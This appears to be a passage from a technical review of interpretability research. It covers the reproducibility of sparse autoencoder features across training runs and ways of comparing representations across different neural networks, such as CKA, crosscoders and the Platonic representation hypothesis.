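The two candidates are equally close to "dog" in direction. Any one-to-one matching leaves one of them without a partner, making it look as if the first dictionary had missed it. Many-to-one matching links both to "dog", which hides that neither is equivalent to it. The test by effect gives different results depending on which feature is used as the baseline. Relative to the effect of removing "dog", the difference between removing "dog" and removing "other dogs" is just small enough to pass at 0.25. Removing "other dogs" has a smaller effect, so relative to that effect the same difference is a third, and the pair fails.

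Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the forced choice with optimal transport. They give each latent a mass, its share of the dictionary's total squared activity. They then move the first dictionary's mass onto the second, keeping the total mass moved, weighted by how differently the latents fire, as small as possible. In the dog example, three quarters of the mass of "dog" goes to "other dogs" and a quarter to "poodle". In two SAEs trained on a tiny model that writes children's stories, they found a pair of latents that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of one latent's mass went to the other, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the other's mass. Researchers can therefore say that two latents are partly the same, and how large the shared part is. These fractions depend on the texts used, and Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the fractions do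 not establish that two latents mean the same thing.

### Changing only the seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by the directions the latents add and once by the encoder weights that determine when they fire. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 per cent.

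Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire. Its assigned partner had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and responded to short strings inside longer words.

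Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75 per cent did. Roughly half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These latents look more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different and the test did not use the encoder weights. One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching selected almost the same latents.

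Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contribute little. Removing stable latents from the reconstruction did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their firing less often. The unstable ones also tended to have shallower triggers. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 38.9 per cent of them but only 11.3 per cent of stable latents. Suvorikova and colleagues got similar results. In three language models, the weakest latents, which together had a tenth of the activity, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between seeds, while the strongest, with half the activity, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent.

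As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the remaining latents could still score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the network learned, and reappearance is better evidence.

### The effect of the SAE's design

The method an SAE uses to keep its latents sparse also affects how much two runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2. The table shows three of them at similar levels of activity. "TopK" keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, and "JumpReLU" learns a firing threshold for each latent.

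| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The design with a penalty is the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK more dependent on the seed, but Song and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025. Some of this disagreement may come from how many latents never fire in each kind of SAE, and whether researchers count them.

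Longer training reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, that share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion training tokens.

### Different latents, same subspace

If a latent from one SAE doesn't reappear in another, the second SAE may not capture that information at all, or it may represent the same information with different directions. The second case can occur with the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If another SAE learns the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees, each latent's nearest neighbour in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents match even though both SAEs represent the same plane.

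Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but the latents for it had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents effectively spanned about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. The main dimensions found with one seed also described the unstable latents from other seeds well, but any two subspaces that large will overlap to some extent. A linear classifier provides stronger evidence. It learned to identify one run's unstable latents from their directions and did almost as well on another run's. So the unstable latents come from a recognisable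 region of the space, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that every unstable latent is a rotated version of something stable.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether an SAE could find a canonical list of features. They define a canonical list as unique, complete and atomic (its features do not break down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

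One test of an SAE's completeness is to insert latents from a larger SAE into it. If the reconstruction improves, the latent added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. Latents that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete, not just coarser.

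Latents in larger dictionaries may represent combinations of features rather than atomic ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents uses two, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination and use only one at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of 49,152 latents. It described each direction as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time.

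The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so they leave out much of the "Einstein" latent. Even if a direction can be written as a sum of parts, the network may not build it that way. As in the earlier example of the elephant and its attributes, GPT-2 might use both the whole direction and its parts.

### The case for a single list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single list of features could still produce most of this variation. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations thoroughly. Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is essentially unique. Any shorter list that also describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features for some vectors.

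They also prove that a small SAE recovers the most common features on the list first, if training goes well and the number of active latents is right. Suppose someone always sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for "tree with pavement" would save words until she had to describe a tree on its own. Separate words work better across both cases, so they are the better choice even in a small vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary keeps them and adds rarer words.

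Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Counting only pairs in which neither latent had another candidate lowered that range slightly, to between 25 and 57 per cent, so near-duplicates explain little of the agreement. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gave a median overlap of 1 per cent.

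The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in large enough dictionaries. In one case, the latent that best detected words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and separate latents took over "ab", "ap" and "as", but it improved again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones.

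This last result may explain why Leask and colleagues found so many combinations. Their SAEs all averaged between 35 and 44 active latents, whatever their size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew. An SAE that can use only about 40 latents at a time is more likely to merge "blue" and "square". But Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents reduces agreement between seeds, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues.

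Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds. This is consistent with a fixed list of features, since the extra latents would stand for rarer features that training recovers less reliably. But it is also what one would expect if there were no fixed list beyond the common features. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) found a similar contrast between layers when they compared SAEs of different sizes on a much smaller network trained on chemical formulas. In the early layers, latents had an average cosine above 0.92 with their nearest neighbours, but in deeper layers the larger SAE recovered fewer of them.

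### Working well without being reproducible

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without containing reproducible latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstructions were only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and very close with 25 million. Scores on several other standard tests did not improve consistently with more data.

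The latents themselves converged much more slowly. The table gives the percentage of latents whose directions and encoder weights both matched the same latent in the full version, and the percentage for which both cosine similarities also exceeded 0.7.

| Training tokens | TopK variant: same partner | TopK variant: close match | Penalty: same partner | Penalty: close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
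| 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 | 85.3 | 47.3 |

Having the same partner is, on its own, only weak evidence of a shared feature. In one pair with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

Some of the agreement may also come from starting both runs from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, 2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their initial weights. The latents at index 2,782 have an alignment below 0.2, so by the end of training they had little in common except perhaps those initial weights.

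### Comparing effects

Li tested whether matched latents have the same effect when removed. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors, with five SAEs in each of three settings. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched each one by direction to a latent in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed the two latents in each pair in separate runs. A pair passed if the error between the two resulting changes in the network's output was at most 0.25.

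| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second SAE had random directions, so the successes are not due to chance. Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7 for both the directions and the encoder weights. But at DINOv2's layer 6, two fifths of the pairs that were this close failed, so a study that counted close pairs there would overstate how many latents are interchangeable.

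If simple splitting caused most of the failures, a combination of latents should succeed where a single match fails, just as "poodle" and "other dogs" together reproduce "dog". Li fitted the best weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. At DINOv2's layer 6, this only raised the number of passes from 304 to 345, and the gains elsewhere were similarly small. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these networks. Rotation within a shared subspace is still possible, because a fixed weighted sum cannot always reproduce a rotated latent's firing pattern.

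Researchers can usually skip the compute-heavy part of this test, which is running the rest of the network after the SAE's layer. Applying Li's formula at that layer correctly predicted the outcome for at least 98.7 per cent of pairs on the first set of test images. This shortcut can fail, as it did on images that Li had not used before, where one pair had an error of 0.18 at that layer but 0.45 at the output.

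### Attempts to stabilise dictionaries

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes to the data can considerably alter the dictionary of an ordinary SAE, whose directions can point anywhere. It proposes requiring each direction to be a weighted average of activation vectors from real data, with positive weights that sum to 1, and reports that this makes the dictionary more stable.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the improvement to the starting point. The archetypal SAEs started with directions at the centres of clusters in the data. Every run computed the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. When Brzozowski and Chung gave both kinds random starts on Pythia-160M, runs of each kind became more alike during training, but the ordinary ones did so faster. After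 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.17 for the ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for the archetypal ones.

Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in the measurement. The activation vectors in a layer often share a large component, so they all point in roughly the same direction from zero. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in Pythia from 0.36 to almost zero. Without this correction, latents close to the mean look similar even when they respond to different things.

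Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs from separate runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far more stable latents. The further training made some latents less stable, which suggests that the less reproducible directions also help somewhat with reconstruction.

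### What the disagreement counts against

Instability is weak evidence against any particular latent. In the same layer of GPT-2, almost none of the latents or nearly 10 per cent of them appear unstable, depending on how the SAE enforces sparsity. An unstable latent may still fire reliably on one kind of text. But anyone who bases a conclusion on it should show that it recurs in other runs or that removing it has the predicted effect, because a plausible description would be easy to find even in a random network.

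The disagreement counts more clearly against the method. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE's loss has many local minima (solutions that no small change improves), and that different seeds lead to different ones. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same dictionary if the amounts are large enough. This holds only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features, and more data cannot make up for either condition failing.

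The second condition raises the question of whether there is a single correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", one of many ways to divide up the space. That seems too pessimistic for common features, which reappear across seeds, sizes and collections of text. For rare features, the evidence doesn't yet favour a single list, and if some of them share a plane with no preferred axes, a better method would report the plane instead. Researchers could test this by training very large SAEs with different seeds and suitable numbers of active latents. Features that were unstable in smaller dictionaries should become stable in larger ones if Peng and colleagues are right, but should remain unstable at any size if the features share a plane with no preferred axes.

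Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that a dictionary is right, because SAEs trained with the same loss function can have the same errors. For example, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so every run could learn an "animal" latent that fails to fire for dogs.

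## Comparing concepts across different trained models

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network describe the same activation vectors, so researchers can compare the directions of their latents. But separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system, so the angle between a direction in one network and a direction in another has no meaning. Their activation spaces may also have different numbers of dimensions.

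### Why raw comparison fails

A network might have three hidden neurons that detect wheels, fur and grass, and score a photograph for "animal" by computing −h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.5h₃. A dog on a lawn gives the activation vector (0, 2, 1) and a score of 4.5. Moving the grass neuron and its outgoing weight to the front changes the vector to (1, 0, 2), but the score is still 4.5, and the scores of all other photographs stay the same too. The cosine between the two vectors, however, is only 0.4. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, and for a layer of 512 neurons the number of possible orders has 1,167 digits.

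As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the residual stream also allows rotations, but a row of ReLU neurons does not. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees turns (0, 2, 1) into (−1.41, 1.41, 1), and ReLU would replace −1.41 with zero.

If the next step only takes weighted sums, stretching the activations can also leave the outputs unchanged. For example, we can double a coordinate and halve the weights that multiply it. More generally, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a model computing its outputs as Wh gives the same outputs if we replace h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V. Unlike a rotation, a stretch does not preserve the distances between activation vectors.

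Researchers compare how two networks respond to the same inputs. Some comparisons test for shared geometry, meaning that the networks arrange the inputs in similar ways. Others test for shared concepts, meaning that a particular neuron, direction or latent in one network has a counterpart in the other.

### Matching, similarity scores and fitted maps

The most direct method is to pair neurons from different networks whose responses are correlated. Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and others did this in *Convergent Learning* (2016) with image networks trained from different seeds. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. Some small groups of neurons covered the same subspace in different networks, although the individual neurons did not match.

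Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without pairing anything. The researcher runs both networks on the same m inputs and, for each network, makes an m-by-m table of the dot products between every two activation vectors. She then centres each table, so that every row and column sums to zero. Write K for the first network's centred table and L for the second's. The score is the cosine similarity between the tables:

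CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The CKA score between two layers does not change if one layer's neurons are reordered, or if its activations are rotated, uniformly scaled or all shifted by the same vector. It can change if the activations are stretched along one direction. Two layers can score 1 even if no two neurons match, since one layer may be a rotated copy of the other. A rare concept has little influence on the score because few inputs contain it, so two networks could score close to 1 even if only one of them had the concept.

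Neighbour overlap is a looser measure. For each input, the researcher finds the k inputs with the most similar activation vectors in each network, then calculates the share of these neighbours that the networks have in common. Unlike CKA, it depends only on which distances are shorter, not on how much shorter.

A third approach is to fit a map that predicts one network's activations from the other's, usually by linear regression. In a variant called stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2015 in which early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than later ones. As with probes, a good fit is weaker evidence of similarity when the map is more flexible.

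These methods can disagree even on the two XOR networks from the start of the report, which give identical answers. The table compares the networks' middle layers over the four possible inputs.

| Comparison of networks A and B | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation under the best pairing of neurons | −0.33 |
| CKA | 0.20 |
| Share of B's variation that a linear map from A predicts | 33% |
| Correlation between h₁ + h₂ in A and h₁ + h₂ in B | −1 |

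The last row shows the match along the diagonal direction described earlier. The linear map predicts B's activity along this direction perfectly, but when only one input is on, it cannot predict which one, because A does not carry that information. So the two networks share a concept exactly even though their geometries have little in common.

### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Researchers can train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several models together instead of finding features in each model and then matching them. For two models, A and B, the crosscoder takes the activation vectors that both produce for the same input and computes a single list of latent strengths. Each latent has one vector for A and another for B. If its vector for B has almost no length, the latent appears to be unique to A.

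The sparsity penalty can make a concept that both models share look unique to one of them. In a common design, the penalty for each latent is λ times its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 in model A and 0.04 in model B. As in an ordinary SAE, the best solution lowers each contribution by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, A's contribution falls to 0.95 and B's falls to zero, so the concept looks unique to A.

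This design also does not favor one shared latent over two separate ones. If a concept is equally strong in both models, a single latent with a direction in each gives exactly the same loss as one latent for model A and another for model B that always fire together. The separate latents would make a shared concept look like two model-specific ones.

False sharing arises from correlated concepts. Suppose model A detects huskies, model B detects snow, and huskies and snow always appear together in the data. One latent with a husky direction in A and a snow direction in B reconstructs both activations. If the crosscoder can use only a fixed number of latents per input, merging the two concepts also leaves room for another latent.

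A universal SAE has a separate encoder for each model but a common set of latents. The latents computed from any one model must reconstruct the activations of all of them. This encourages the latents to represent information the models share, since latents computed from one model can't reliably carry information that model lacks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries this way on pairs of image networks from the DINO and CLIP families. In most cases, latents computed from one network predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because training directly rewarded the latents for this prediction.

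### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that visible things are shadows of ideal forms. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for a single task, larger models are more likely to find a good representation, and training favours simple solutions.

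"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly relies on neighbour overlap with k = 10, measured on 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. An image network processed the images and a language model processed the captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image networks. This trend was weak when similarity was measured with CKA instead.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with larger collections. For the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap was 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs, compared with about 0.01 by chance. It fell to 0.008 when they searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs. When they counted only the nearest neighbour (k = 1), it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew.

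The reason is that a small collection contains few close neighbours. If it has only two photographs of cars, an image network will probably pair them, and a language model will probably pair their captions. In a larger collection, the image network may match a car with one photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but arrange the members of a category differently. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions removed this difference.

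The overlap stayed stable when k was kept at 1 per cent of the collection's size. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that the collapse at fixed k is at least partly a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions of items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' explanation. The evidence supports convergence on coarse geometry, which is a much weaker claim than convergence on a common representation of reality.

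### Correcting the scores for chance

Similarity scores also need a baseline. If we shuffle which of B's activation vectors goes with which input in the XOR example, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is 0.6. The observed score of 0.2 is below that, so it isn't evidence of even weak similarity. The baseline is extreme here because there are so few inputs, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the same problem affects large models. Chance levels of CKA rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider models can look more alike. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

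Their correction is as follows:

1. Compute the score s that would normally be reported, including any search over layers.
2. Shuffle the pairing between the two models' inputs many times, and compute the score again in the same way each time.
3. Find a threshold t that only about 5 per cent of these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if that is negative.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

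Shi and colleagues object that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold for the best score, even if the best match is elsewhere. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the maximum over layers changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. With a fixed layer, either in the middle of the model or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether the global geometry converges is therefore still an open question.

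*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for global agreement between models by comparing their minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Shi and colleagues prove that it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so most of the apparent agreement on global structure was agreement on nearest neighbours.

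None of these scores establishes what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without some account of what determines a representation's content, apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations. For example, two networks could both place images of huskies close together, one because of the dogs' shape and the other because of the snow in the background.

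### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that what networks share is a set of facts about which objects have which attributes. In their model, an activation vector is

h = A(z ⊙ m) + noise.

The list z contains a 1 for each attribute the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks, and is the same for every network. The list m gives the strength of each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the attributes' directions. Both m and A can differ between networks. Objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in any good network, but the exact distances depend on m, A and the noise. This would explain why networks agree better on neighbours than on distances.

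Features extracted with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often agreed better between models than the original activations did. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results improved agreement consistently. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The pattern suggested noise proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise.

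The word-frequency result is good evidence that limited data causes some of the disagreement. The result for sparse features is less direct evidence that models share attributes. Bangachev and colleagues compared tables of similarities between inputs, which stay the same if the latents are reordered. Two models can agree on such a table even if no latent in one has a one-to-one match in the other.

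### How superposition can hide agreement

Networks may also share more concepts than their raw activations suggest. Suppose two networks each store the same six unrelated features in three neurons. One network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. Even under the best pairing, matched neurons share only one of their two features, so their correlation is 0.5. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that a neuron for one feature has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a neuron that combines it equally with two others.

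They tested this on small networks that had to store up to 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different seeds did arrange their shared features differently. For almost every neuron, the closest match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons greatly increased agreement between networks with 16 or 32 neurons. It reduced agreement between networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks had stored few of the same features.

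Liu and colleagues derived the CKA score for two networks that store the same n features in m neurons each, in independent random arrangements. The score is about m/(m + n), which is only 0.09 for 1,000 features and 100 neurons. Both networks can still retain the information despite this low score. If no more than 10 features are active at once, compressed sensing theory implies that roughly 10 × ln(1,000/10), or 46, neurons are enough to recover them, up to a constant factor.

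The scores can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose two other networks each have 500 neurons and 1,000 features, but share only half of those features. The same derivation gives them a CKA of about 0.17. This is higher than the score for the pair that shares every feature, because these two networks compress their features less.

This offers another explanation for the trend behind the Platonic hypothesis. If larger models compress their features less, their scores could rise with size even if the features they share do not change. The calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that the arrangements are unrelated, so it shows only how large the effect can be. Comparing SAE latents avoids some of the problem but adds another, because even SAEs trained on the same network disagree substantially. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered most of the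 hidden agreement, but the researchers had given them the correct number of features.

### Object dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, came closer to comparing individual concepts. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and 162 image models. For each model, they made a table S of how similar every two photographs were in the second-to-last layer. They then approximated it as

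S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column, which they call a dimension, gives every photograph a weight. In one dimension, for example, the photographs with high weights might all show food.

The dimensions of each pair of models were matched one to one, and each match was scored by its squared cosine, corrected for chance. A dimension's universality is its average score across all the other models. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The practical maximum is about 0.84, which is the median agreement when the method analyses the same model twice from different random starts.

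| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

The first four rows show that the dimensions shared by trained models depend on learning. The last row shows that agreement alone is not evidence of learned concepts, because networks with random weights agree with one another at least as much as trained ones do. They presumably agree because they process the same images in similar ways, but the dimensions they share differ from those shared by trained models.

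The most universal dimensions were the easiest to interpret. People looked at the photographs with the highest weights in each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear property shared by the photographs in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by an object or concept, sometimes together with a visual property. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted both human similarity judgements and activity in the macaque visual cortex more accurately.

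Universality was not related to a model's size or its accuracy at labelling photographs. This fits poorly with the idea that more capable models converge, although the study covers only image models and uses a different measure. Universality did seem to depend on the training task. Networks trained on a single narrow task, such as removing noise from images, had low universality. Among these, the networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest.

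Removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table no more than removing a model-specific one. The universal dimensions therefore do not account for most of the geometry. Much of what is specific to each model is also hard for people to interpret.

A dimension here is a pattern across photographs, which may not correspond to any one direction inside the network. The study is therefore good evidence that models group objects in some of the same ways, but weaker evidence that they compute with the same features. One-to-one matching also works badly when one model's dimension is split across several in another, a problem it also has with SAE latents. Mahner and colleagues considered counting a dimension as shared if a positive mixture of another model's dimensions could reproduce it. They preferred one-to-one matching, the stricter test, because a mixture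 of several loosely related dimensions could also approximate the dimension.

### Equal behaviour, different internals

Networks that behave alike can work differently inside, as the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition show. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2025) gives a more visual example. It studies small networks that each draw one picture by computing a colour from the position of each pixel. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to vary. The researchers trained others in the usual way to draw the same pictures.

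The networks produced almost identical outputs from different internal representations. In the bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as how far the mouth was open. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the skull in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network splits up what belongs together and mixes what should be separate. Training a network to draw just one skull does little to make it learn what skulls have in common, so the result may not carry over to models trained on varied data. It does show that a network can produce a perfect output without having an orderly representation.

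A language model's outputs can constrain its representations. Suppose two models give every possible next token the same probability on every input, and each computes its scores as Wh, where h is the final activation vector and W has one row per token. The two models' scores must then be equal, apart from a constant added to all of an input's scores. If the rows of each model's W are varied enough for the scores to determine h, a linear map converts one model's final vectors into the other's. This result does not directly apply to earlier layers.

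The guarantee weakens when the outputs are close but not identical. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.000001, with the other tokens keeping their relative probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is only about 0.006. But the token's score relative to the others differs by 6.9, which requires a noticeable difference in the activations or the weights. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models can be arbitrarily close by this measure and still have dissimilar representations. They also define a stricter distance between output probabilities that guarantees similar representations when it is small.

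Training can narrow the remaining freedom in a network's geometry. Shi and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a network without ReLU that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In an idealised form of training, the random starting weights determine how the network stretches its middle layer, so two runs can have different geometry regardless of the amount of training data. Penalising large weights removes this difference. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, two networks trained with different objectives can have the same ordering of all distances but different distances. Experiments on these simple models confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed on trained networks outside the theorems' assumptions.

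If two representations differ only by a linear map, that map matches every direction in one space with a direction in the other, including directions that neither network uses. So even an exact linear match doesn't identify which directions are concepts. To identify them, researchers need a further assumption, such as that only a few concepts are active at a time, or interventions that show which directions each network uses.

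## Matching a network's features to human concepts

Even when a feature appears in many networks, researchers have to work out what it responds to before they can name it. They can often do this by describing what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common, but the resulting label can fit those strong activations and little else. This method may also fail completely if the feature matches no human concept.

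### How a feature gets a label

OpenAI's 2023 project on labelling neurons set the pattern that most researchers still follow, for latents as well as neurons:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts or images and record how strongly the feature fires on each.
2. Show a language model some of the inputs that excite the feature most, and have it write a description.
3. Give the description to a second model, along with new inputs, and have it predict how strongly the feature fires on each.
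4. Compare the predictions with the real activations, for example by their correlation.

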